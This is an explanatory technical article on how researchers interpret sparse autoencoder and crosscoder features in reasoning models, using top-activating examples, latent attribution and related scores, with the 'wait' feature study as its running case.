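# Finding out what a sparse feature in a reasoning model means: top-activating examples and Patchscope decoding

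## What a sparse feature is and what a claim about its meaning asserts

A sparse feature is a direction in a language model's internal activity that a small auxiliary network has learned to isolate. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs, describe models in terms of sparse features because a feature is often easier to understand than a neuron. The auxiliary network gives each feature a number but no label, so researchers have to find out what it means. One way is to collect the passages on which the feature is most active and look for what they have in common. Another, called Patchscope, is to insert the feature into a separate run of the model and see which words the model produces. Researchers now apply both methods to reasoning models, language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

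### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Wait", "wait", " Wait" and " wait" are four different tokens because capitals and leading spaces matter. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

The model has one running vector, the residual stream, at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The attention part of each layer also brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at one word can reflect the text before it. The stream does no computing of its own, and whatever one layer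 adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. An experimenter can therefore add a vector at a middle layer, and the later layers will process it like anything else in the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, which form the next-token distribution. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and starts again. It therefore computes the probability of "wait" from the residual stream at the token before it.

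A reasoning model produces text in the same way, but it writes its thoughts between an opening and a closing think tag before giving its answer. One such model is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which the hosting company Featherless describes as a version of Llama-3.1-8B further trained on reasoning data generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1 (*deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, 2025). *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) quotes part of the model's response to a request for three primes that add up to 100. After finding 2, 19 and 79, the model writes "Wait, but just to make sure there are no other combinations" and looks for a solution without 2. This fails because the other primes are all odd, and three odd numbers have an odd sum.

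### From neurons to sparse features

Individual neurons in a network are mostly hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so we learn very little from knowing that it is active. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but this causes few problems as long as only a few are in use at once. There is even less reason to interpret the individual coordinates of the residual stream because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior.

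A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of vectors recorded at one place in the model, and it has two halves. The encoder takes a residual-stream vector $\mathbf{a}$ of $n$ numbers and computes $m$ feature activations, with $m$ usually much larger than $n$:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{a}) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

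The decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{a})\,\mathbf{v}_k$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature activation $f_k$ is zero when feature $k$ is absent and increases the more strongly the feature is present. An active feature contributes its feature vector $\mathbf{v}_k$, column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the stream. Training minimises the squared difference between $\mathbf{a}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on 8 billion vectors recorded from a layer of only 512 neurons.

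In a toy example with four features and zero biases, the vector is $\mathbf{a} = (5, 4, -2)$.

| Feature | Encoder weights | Weights times $\mathbf{a}$ | Activation | Feature vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−1, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 1) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (0, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 | (2, 2, −1) |

Only A and D are active, so the decoder adds 1 × (1, 0, 0) and 2 × (2, 2, −1) and recovers (5, 4, −2) exactly. A real SAE's reconstruction would have some error.

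The learned features are one possible description of the model, and others may fit as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which sets out a theory of deep learning, points out that if two real features always occur together, training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. This is a practical concern with reasoning models because if "wait" nearly always comes with a check of earlier work, a single learned feature may represent both the word and the check.

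### Two models, one set of features

To see what reasoning training did to a model, one would like to have the same features in the model before and after. Two separate SAEs would give two unrelated numberings. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that works on several sets of activations at once. In the two-model form, the base model (B) and the reasoning model (R) process the same text, and at each token the crosscoder takes in both residual streams:

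$$\mathbf{f} = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{B}\mathbf{a}^{B} + W_{\text{enc}}^{R}\mathbf{a}^{R} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{a}}^{B} = W_{\text{dec}}^{B}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{B}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}^{R} = W_{\text{dec}}^{R}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}^{R}$$

The two models now share one activation for each feature, but each model has its own feature vector. Suppose feature D from the toy case had the vector (2, 2, −1) in the base model and (2, −2, −1) in the reasoning model. An activation of 2 would add (4, 4, −2) to the base model's reconstruction and (4, −4, −2) to the reasoning model's.

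The lengths of the two vectors give a rough idea of which model uses the feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual measure, which is the length of the base vector divided by the sum of both lengths. A value near 1 marks a feature specific to the base model, and a value near 0.5 marks a shared one. A value near 0 is only weak evidence that the feature is new in the trained model. The sparsity penalty in a standard crosscoder grows with the length of the vectors, and according to *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), it can shrink a base vector to zero even when the base model contains the feature.

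Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. Nearly all the shared features had closely aligned vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the vectors was very low or negative. They suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, though they had not looked into this in depth. If so, each of these features has the same trigger in both models but a different effect in each.

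### What fires a feature and what the feature does

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses "backtracking" to mean that a model abandons its current line of reasoning to pursue another solution, and "reflection" to mean that it revisits and verifies earlier steps. Someone who calls a feature "a backtracking feature" claims both that it fires where the text backtracks and seldom elsewhere, and that adding its vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely to backtrack.

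The first assertion is about the encoder. The activation $f_k$ depends on the encoder's weights and bias but not on the decoder, so replacing the feature vector $\mathbf{v}_k$ with random numbers would not change the top-activating examples. These examples therefore test only the first assertion. The second assertion is about the decoder and how the layers above use the feature vector. A Patchscope tests only this assertion, because it inserts $\mathbf{v}_k$ into a run on an unrelated prompt without using the encoder, so changing the encoder's weights would not affect the output probabilities.

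Training loosely connects a feature's vector to the tokens where the feature is active, because the vector has to help rebuild the stream at those tokens. The vector is therefore at least part of what the stream contains there. But as Bricken and colleagues note, training doesn't use a feature's downstream effects. Their criteria for a good decomposition separately require that one can interpret when each feature is active and that one can interpret what it does to later layers. They also require the two interpretations to be consistent.

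In the toy case, D's encoder and decoder directions differ. Its encoder weights involve only the third number, while its decoder vector changes all three and the first two most. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 1/3. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured the same quantity in real SAEs. On Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, it averaged about 0.8 in most layers and fell to about 0.55 in early ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was well below the Gemma values at every depth. Those were ordinary SAEs on the base model, and a crosscoder that includes the reasoning version could differ, but the result gives no reason to assume that the encoder and decoder directions are interchangeable in this family of models.

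Even identical directions would not establish what a feature does, because later layers can turn a trace of one word into the prediction of another. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a layer-8 feature of Gemma-2 that fires on the word "primary". When they set its activation very high and had the model continue the phrase "She saw a", the output collapsed into repetitions of "school", as though "primary" had been the previous word. At moderate strengths they saw no effect. They also describe a layer-22 feature whose vector points toward "hair" and close variants. At the right strength, it led the model to write fluently about a girl whose hair was a mess, but none of the tokens on which it fired most strongly was among the twenty that its vector most favours.

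Arad and colleagues sampled 6,800 features across the layers of two Gemma-2 models and gave each two scores. The input score is the share of the tokens most strongly activating the feature that are also among the twenty tokens its vector most promotes. The output score measures how much increasing the feature's activation promotes those twenty tokens. Few features scored high on both. High input scores clustered in early layers and high output scores in late ones, while both scores were low in the middle layers.

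Liu and Deng found a similar gap in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B. They tested whether a feature's encoder weights line up with a coherent group of input tokens, and whether its vector lines up with a coherent group of output tokens. The share of features that pass the first test starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model, while the share that pass the second rises from near zero to over 50% at the final layer. Around layer 11, fewer than 1% of features passed either test. Where a vector does line up with particular tokens, the alignment is informative. At layer 16, removing such a feature changed the logit of its top token by a median of 1.2, compared with 0.11 for another feature with a vector of about the same length. But for most features at that depth, a short list of words is unlikely to fully describe the meaning on either the input or the output side.

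A reader of top-activating examples could therefore make two mistakes about backtracking. They might conclude that a feature causes backtracking because it fires in every passage that backtracks. But the feature might only mark, for later layers, that a new attempt has begun, in which case its vector would cause no backtracking. They might also take a feature for a punctuation feature because it fires on unremarkable full stops, and miss that it pushes the model toward "wait".

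### The "wait" study

Troitskii and colleagues asked whether the internal state of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B just before it writes "wait" contains information that shapes its subsequent reasoning. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, had already used crosscoders to look for reasoning features in distilled models. Troitskii and colleagues looked only for features related to "wait", a word that often accompanies self-correction. Their crosscoder has 32,768 features and covers the residual stream after layer 15 in both the reasoning model and its base version. They used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributes to the probability of "wait", a method called latent attribution, and selected the 50 features that raise it most and the 50 that lower it most. They read top-activating examples for these 100 features and steered the model by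 adding each feature's vector to the residual stream as it generated text. Patchscope decoding appears in an appendix as "an additional check", with results averaged over each group of 50.

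## Choosing which features to examine

The layer-15 crosscoder in the "wait" study has 32,768 features. Examining all of them, at 100 top-activating examples each, would require reading more than three million passages. Researchers therefore use a score to pick a shortlist, and what they learn afterwards holds only for the features on it. For instance, if features score higher for firing on the word "wait", researchers learn little about how the model reasons from finding that most of the shortlist fires on "wait".

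### Latent attribution

Troitskii and colleagues scored features by their effect on the next token. They cut a response off immediately before a "wait" and added up the probabilities that the model gives to the wait tokens at that point:

$$M(x) = \sum_{y \in Y_{\text{wait}}} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, and $Y_{\text{wait}}$ contains "wait" with and without a capital or a leading space. The contribution of feature $j$ is the amount by which $M$ falls when one sets the feature's activation to zero at the last token:

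$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j \leftarrow 0)$$

A positive $m_j$ means that the feature was making "wait" more likely. Measuring $m_j$ exactly for every feature takes one normal run of the model plus one run per feature, or 32,769 runs per text. One could skip the inactive features, since their activations are already zero, but the runs would still add up over hundreds of texts.

There is a cheaper estimate. An active feature adds $f_j \mathbf{v}_j$ to the residual stream $\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{v}_j$ is its vector in the reasoning model, so removing the feature changes the stream to $\mathbf{a} - f_j \mathbf{v}_j$. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M$ gives the rate at which $M$ changes with each number in the stream. If $M$ kept changing at that rate all the way, the new value would be

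$$M(\mathbf{a} - f_j\mathbf{v}_j) \approx M(\mathbf{a}) - f_j\,\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M$$

and so

$$\hat{m}_j(x) = f_j(x)\;\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} M(x)$$

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient, and a multiplication then gives the estimates for all 32,768 features at once. This technique is called attribution patching. It already existed for other parts of a model, and Troitskii and colleagues extended it to crosscoders.

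Suppose a toy model computes $M$ by subtracting half the second number in the stream from the first, adding a constant and passing the result through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If $M$ is 0.2, its gradient is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1, −0.5, 0) = (0.16, −0.08, 0).

| Feature | Activation | Feature vector | Vector · gradient | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 2 | (0.5, 0, 1) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.116 |
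| F | 1 | (0, 2, 0) | −0.16 | −0.16 | −0.205 |
| G | 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | (3, 0, 0) | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

E promotes "wait" and F suppresses it. G is the most active feature, but its vector points in a direction that doesn't affect $M$, so it scores zero. H would promote "wait" more strongly than any of the others, but it is inactive, so it also scores zero. The estimates have the right signs but the wrong sizes, because the logistic curve is not a straight line. They make E and F look equally important, although F matters nearly twice as much.

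### The top 50 and the bottom 50

Troitskii and colleagues averaged the estimates over many texts and kept the 50 features with the highest averages and the 50 with the lowest, which together make up 0.3% of the crosscoder's features. Because they selected by rank, each list would have 50 features even if only ten features had any real effect.

It is unclear how many texts went into the averages. The October 2025 preprint starts from 500 of the model's responses, 193 of which contain a wait token. Taking every "wait" with some reasoning before it gives 350 texts. But the preprint also reports 620 rollouts (sampled responses), each ending right before its first "wait". These cannot come from the same 500 responses, because only 193 of those contain a "wait" and each has only one first "wait". Troitskii and colleagues give only the 350 in the published version (*Findings of EMNLP 2025*), so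 that figure is safer to cite. They may have computed the scores on a larger collection that neither version describes.

The two versions also define the score differently. The published one uses the logarithm of the summed probability and adds up each feature's contributions over a window of tokens, whereas the preprint uses only the last token. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by $M$. At the last token, this doesn't change the order of the features within a text, but it changes how much each text counts in the average. Scores are multiplied by 100 in a text where "wait" had a 1% chance, but only by 2 where it had a 50% chance. The two formulas could therefore produce different lists. Both versions show the same example features in the same groups, so presumably only one formula was used to make the lists.

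All the texts end at a point where the model wrote "wait", so the bottom 50 features this rule selects are ones that made the word less likely but didn't prevent it. A feature that usually prevents "wait" would be active mostly outside the sample.

Next-token probabilities also add up to one, so anything that makes "So" or "Therefore" more likely makes "wait" less likely. The bottom group can therefore include features for any continuation other than "wait", which may have little in common. The top group can include features that signal the start of a new sentence and raise the probability of "But" and "Hmm" as much as "Wait". Scoring "wait" relative to other sentence openers would filter out these sentence-start features.

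Finally, the score measures the effect on only one token. A model can also reconsider with "Alternatively" or with no marker at all, and a feature that drives only these kinds of reconsidering would get a low score. A feature would also get a low score if removing it alone changes little because another feature does the same job.

### Scores based on when a feature fires

Many studies of reasoning features choose them by activation alone. One common approach is to run the model on reasoning text and on ordinary text and look for features that are more active on the first. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did this with Cohen's d, a standard measure of the distance between two groups. They took the highest activation of feature $i$ in each text, averaged these maxima over the reasoning texts (R) and the non-reasoning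 texts (NR), and divided the difference by the pooled standard deviation:

$$d_i = \frac{\text{mean}_i(\text{R}) - \text{mean}_i(\text{NR})}{\text{SD}_i}$$

They sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, cut them to 64 tokens and kept the 100 features with the highest $d$. One of their models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with an SAE of 65,536 features at layer 19. The top 100 features for this model had a mean $d$ of 0.675 when the reasoning texts were solutions to mathematics problems and 0.781 when they were answers to general questions. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. A $d$ of 0.675 would mean that a random reasoning text has a higher maximum than a random ordinary text about 68% of the time, if the maxima followed two bell curves of equal width.

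The ordinary text was general web text, which differs from worked solutions in subject, layout and vocabulary as well as in reasoning, so a high $d$ could come from any of these differences. Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect word-like features at the top of the list. They model the stream during reasoning as a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", plus a component that varies with how the reasoning is phrased. The cue lies along one direction, while the varying component is spread over many. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero.

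For example, suppose the cue and the varying component each have a typical length of 1, the varying component is spread over 100 directions, and $\lambda/2$ is 0.3. The cue shrinks to a length of 0.7. The other coordinates are typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero, and by the paper's theorem less than 0.3% of the varying component's expected squared length remains. This is an idealized model of the decomposition, not of how a real SAE trains. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, in which inserting a few words into ordinary text was often enough to activate the chosen features.

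Cohen's $d$ is also poor at finding rare features. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 in 2% of reasoning texts and never in ordinary text. Its $d$ is only about 0.2, because its average activation is low compared with the spread. A feature for abandoning an approach could easily show this pattern in 64-token extracts.

Another option is to compare two models and start with the features whose activations differ most. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe earlier work at OpenAI that did this with a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning.

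Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary instead. They compared how often words occur in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems. From the words with the largest increase they removed those that are common in books, then picked ten that they judged to be signs of reasoning. Their ReasonScore measures how much of a feature's activity falls near these ten words:

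$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_R)}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_R)}\, H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg R})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg R})}$$

$D_R$ contains the tokens in a window around each reasoning word, from two tokens before it to three after, and $D_{\neg R}$ contains all other tokens. $\mu$ is the feature's average activation, and dividing it by the sum over all features gives its share of the total. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it is all around a single word to 1 if it is perfectly even. With $\alpha$ set to 0.7, as in the paper, a feature that is equally active around five of the words keeps 78% of its first term, and one equally active around two keeps 43%.

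A feature that responds to only one of the ten words gets zero for the first term of ReasonScore, so the method would reject a pure "wait" feature that latent attribution might rank first. It instead favors features that are active around hesitation and changes of direction in general. It cannot find reasoning that happens far from these words, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary may not cover every pattern.

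They computed the score on 10 million tokens for the SAE that Ma and colleagues later used, and kept the top 200 features, or 0.3% of the total. They then reviewed each one and retained 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They could not confidently classify the other 154, more than three quarters of the shortlist, because the activation patterns were ambiguous.

### High scores and causal effect

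Cohen's d and ReasonScore don't directly measure a feature's effect on the output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) prove that such scores can't, in general, predict the result of an intervention, however much text one collects. For example, suppose a stream consists of two numbers that are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. Natural text can't reveal this because the two numbers always change together, but the gradient does.

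Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. For each feature, they fitted a straight line relating its score to the model's output across prompts, and compared the slope with the effect that the gradient predicts for adding the feature vector. The median predicted effect was 3 to 5% of the slope. When they set single features to zero, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while the fitted line did so in 17 to 35%. The line scored below 50% partly because they counted a prediction of no change as wrong. It often predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier tokens, because it used only the last token.

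In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical importance test ranked first barely changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The 23rd-ranked feature had been suppressing the right answer, much as the bottom 50 features suppress "wait".

On new prompts, removing groups of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects than removing groups chosen by correlation, in every combination of model and task. In most combinations, the effects were also larger than those of removing groups chosen by difference in means, the score most similar to Cohen's d.

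Guo and colleagues recommend the same quantity, apart from its sign, that Troitskii and colleagues computed for "wait". That supports using latent attribution to find features that affect a chosen word, although none of the four models was a reasoning model and the answers were short. The straight-line estimate also has a limited range. When Guo and colleagues added a vector at the feature's maximum activation, the estimate still gave the right direction for nearly all features, but at five times that strength it was off by more than half for most of them. Setting a feature to zero moves the stream no further than the feature's own activation, so the estimates for "wait" should mostly be within range. Checking the final 100 features exactly would take only 101 runs per text.

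### Sorting features by model

A crosscoder offers one more way to narrow the list, which is to ask whether a feature belongs to the base model, the reasoning model or both. Troitskii and colleagues sorted their 100 features by relative norm difference, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* defines as

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{R}\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{B}\rVert}{\max(\lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{R}\rVert, \lVert\mathbf{v}_j^{B}\rVert)}\right)$$

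when the fine-tuned model is the reasoning model R and the base model is B. A value of 0 means that the feature has no vector in the reasoning model, and a value of 1 that it has none in the base model. The paper's cut-offs are 0 to 0.1 for base-only features, 0.4 to 0.6 for shared ones and 0.9 to 1 for features of the fine-tuned model only. A feature with a base vector of length 1 and a reasoning vector of length 5 scores 0.9, so "fine-tuned only" can include features whose base vector is as much as a fifth as long as the other.

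The base and fine-tuned models shared many of the top 50 features and many of the bottom 50. The bottom group had more fine-tuned-only features than the top group, which Troitskii and colleagues took as a sign that reasoning training produces many features that suppress "wait", as well as features that promote it. Base-only features appeared only in the bottom group. The researchers suggest that these features would make "wait" less likely because the base model wasn't trained to write the word in such places.

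This explanation is hard to reconcile with how they chose the features. Latent attribution multiplies a feature's activation by its vector in the reasoning model. A base-only feature has almost no vector there, so it should score close to zero whatever it does in the base model. Its presence in the bottom 50 suggests either that its activation is unusually high or that the weakest features in that group have very little effect.

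Troitskii and colleagues warn that the sorting itself is also unreliable. Their crosscoder has the standard L1 penalty, which for each feature is its activation times the summed lengths of its two vectors. As the previous section described, this penalty can shrink a base vector to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* (NeurIPS 2025) identifies a second problem, called latent decoupling. Suppose that both models contain the same concept. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature whose two vectors have length 1, which adds a penalty of 2 per unit of activation. It can also use two features, one with a vector only in the base model and one with a vector only in the reasoning model, which add a penalty of 1 each. The total is the same, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature, and a crosscoder that learns the two separate features makes a common concept look like two model-specific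 ones.

To find such cases, the researchers scaled each supposedly fine-tuned-only feature's vector by its activation and calculated what multiple of the result best fits the base model's stream. They divided this multiple by the one calculated the same way for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near zero means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. They applied the test separately to the part of the base stream that the crosscoder reconstructs, which reveals decoupled features, and to the part it misses, which reveals shrunken ones. In an L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, most of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features failed the test.

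A crosscoder with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, did much better, and most of its chat-only features passed. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and doesn't penalize the length of the vectors. The researchers also added features to the base model's stream and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm difference and split them in half. The half with the higher values closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions at the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, features with higher values did no better than the rest. The researchers saw similar problems with L1 crosscoders in models fine-tuned for reasoning, so some of the fine-tuned-only features in the "wait" study are probably present in the base model too.

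Galichin and colleagues studied the same question by training an SAE on the base model and then fine-tuning it in stages on reasoning text and on the reasoning model. They counted a feature as present if some vector in the SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. None of their 46 features was present at the start, and only 4% were present after they added reasoning text alone. After they changed both the text and the model, 51% or 60% were present, depending on which they changed first. They concluded that the features emerge only with reasoning training. But when they switched to the reasoning model and kept ordinary text, none of the 46 was present, even though the features came from that model. An SAE can evidently lack a feature that its model has, so the low figures for the base model are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear.

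## Collecting and reading the top-activating examples

To find where each shortlisted feature fires, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and keep the passages with the highest peak activations. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes a label for the feature.

### From a corpus to a ranked list

The choice of corpus limits what the examples can show. In a reasoning model's transcripts, "wait" usually introduces a doubt, so a feature for the word and a feature for the doubt would have nearly the same examples. General web text also uses "wait" in other senses, such as waiting for a bus, which would separate the two features, but it has few examples of a model abandoning an approach. Baek and Tegmark wanted both kinds of feature, so for *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* they trained their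 crosscoders on 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 200 million tokens of general text. For *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) collected examples only from reasoning transcripts, totaling about 37 million tokens. They had to specify in the instructions for the language model that wrote their labels that "math" or "reasoning" alone was not a useful description, since it would fit every example.

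Troitskii and colleagues recorded activations on 200,000 validation samples from their crosscoder's training data, about 20 million tokens in all, and kept the top 100 samples for each feature. The samples therefore averaged about 100 tokens, while the transcripts that Hu and colleagues used average about 7,500. If the model was given only those 100 tokens, a feature that depends on something much earlier in the reasoning was unlikely to fire.

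The next step is to run the model (or both models, for a crosscoder) and the encoder over the corpus. Each passage $x$ then gets one score for feature $k$, its highest activation at any token $t$:

$$s_k(x) = \max_t f_k(x_{\le t})$$

Giving each passage one score keeps a passage that contains "wait" forty times from filling the list. The subscript indicates that an activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it, so text after the peak can't have caused it. That text may still hint at what the feature predicts.

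Here is a made-up feature on four short passages:

| Passage | Where the feature fires | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The sum is 70. Wait, let me check that. | full stop after "70" (1.9), "Wait" (6.4) | 6.4 |
| But wait, the problem asks for integers. | "But" (3.0), "wait" (5.8) | 5.8 |
| Both bases work. Hmm, is 49 allowed? | full stop after "work" (1.7) | 1.7 |
| The shop opens at nine. Bring cash. | nowhere | 0 |

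Someone who keeps only the top two passages and looks at the strongest token in each will call this a feature for the word "wait". They will miss the third passage, which suggests that the feature also fires just before a hesitation. This matters for the "wait" study because latent attribution used texts that stop right before "wait". In the first passage, it would have measured the activation of 1.9 on the full stop, not the 6.4 on "Wait". A feature's top examples may therefore show it firing on a different kind of token from the one that got it shortlisted.

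Researchers need to exclude some tokens before ranking the examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source pipeline for labelling SAE features. For Google's Gemma models, the researchers discarded activations on the token that marks the beginning of a text, because the SAEs weren't trained on it. Reasoning models may have more tokens that need excluding. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and reported in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) that R1 has tokens with abnormally strong activity near the end of its stock opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", whereas most models have them only at the very start. A ranking by raw activation could fill up with these tokens.

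There is no standard number of examples. Troitskii and colleagues kept 100 passages per feature, while Hu and colleagues gave their labelling model up to 10 and Paulo and colleagues gave theirs 40. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, more examples improved the labels slightly and then stopped helping. They showed 32 tokens per example and found that the exact length made little difference to label quality, but they expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text. Hu and colleagues showed up to 50 tokens before the peak and 20 after it. Even this window may be too short to recognise a feature that fires when the model returns to an assumption it made a page earlier.

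One can also rank whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that token-level attributes explain reasoning behaviour poorly because the same token plays different roles in different contexts. They split each response into sentence-level steps and trained a small SAE of 2,048 features only on the residual stream at the delimiter that ends each step. They first used GPT-5 to label every step as reflection, backtracking or other, then looked up which features were most active on each kind. A step-level feature is harder to mistake for a feature of one word, since every activation comes from a delimiter. However, the activation no longer shows which words within the step matter. Labelling the steps first also limits the search to behaviours already on the list of labels.

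### Writing the label

A reader needs a rule for deciding when a pattern in the examples counts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, called a feature interpretable only if they saw a clear pattern in all of the top 20 examples and in a random selection of weaker ones. They inspected 30 features per SAE, about as many as people can manage when an SAE has thousands.

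To label larger numbers of features, researchers give the examples to a language model. Paulo and colleagues put double angle brackets around the tokens on which the feature fires, list each token's activation after the passage, and ask for a short description of what the examples have in common. They estimate that labelling a million features this way with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200. Including the activations improved the labels slightly, but having the model reason step by step first made no noticeable improvement. Other methods use no examples and instead ask the model under study to describe the feature vector.

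Troitskii and colleagues did both. They inspected the examples by hand and also generated an automated label for each of their 100 features.

### What the examples showed in reasoning models

The features that most raise the probability of "wait" mostly fired on "wait" and "But". Troitskii and colleagues connect these features with backtracking. It makes sense that a feature that promotes "wait" would fire on "But", because the model often writes "But wait". The features that peak on "wait" itself are harder to explain, because they were shortlisted for what they did before the word appeared.

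The features that lower the probability of "wait" had more varied examples, in which the model restarts its thinking or wraps up. Feature 1565 fires on full stops at the end of a reasoning sequence, and feature 32252 fires on the final answer of a mathematical solution. Both fit the way the researchers chose them, since the model is more likely to conclude at these points than to write "wait". But the examples don't show how specific the features are. To know that feature 1565 responds to the end of reasoning and not to full stops in general, one would need to see full stops in the middle of reasoning where it fires weakly or not at all, and a list of the strongest activations doesn't include these.

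Baek and Tegmark ran into the same problem with the word "wait". They sorted their crosscoder features by how specific each was to the reasoning model and had GPT-4o-mini label the 100 at each end. At the reasoning end they found a self-reflection feature. One of its examples is a calculation of the coordinates of a triangle's orthocentre that breaks off with "Wait, let". They also found a feature for verifying computations, whose examples include checks of the digits of a string and of the terms of an expansion. Some features at the base-model end fired on reasoning text too. Baek and Tegmark used evidence other than the examples to conclude that these features represented only the token "wait". Adjusting them didn't make the base model correct itself more, removing reasoning features hardly affected the base model's predictions, and the base model rarely corrects itself anyway.

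Goodfire reports backtracking features in DeepSeek-R1 and has published a database of top-activating examples for every feature in its two SAEs. The announcement lists only a few features that the researchers chose, so it shows that such features exist in a much larger model but not how common they are.

Hu and colleagues trained transcoder adapters on all 28 layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and had GPT-5-mini classify every feature from up to ten top examples and the tokens that the feature's vector promotes. A transcoder is a sparse network that imitates one of a model's MLPs, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately. Their adapter runs alongside the base model's MLP and learns only the difference between the base model's computation and the reasoning model's. Every feature should therefore represent something that reasoning training changed, without the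 unreliable sorting that crosscoders require.

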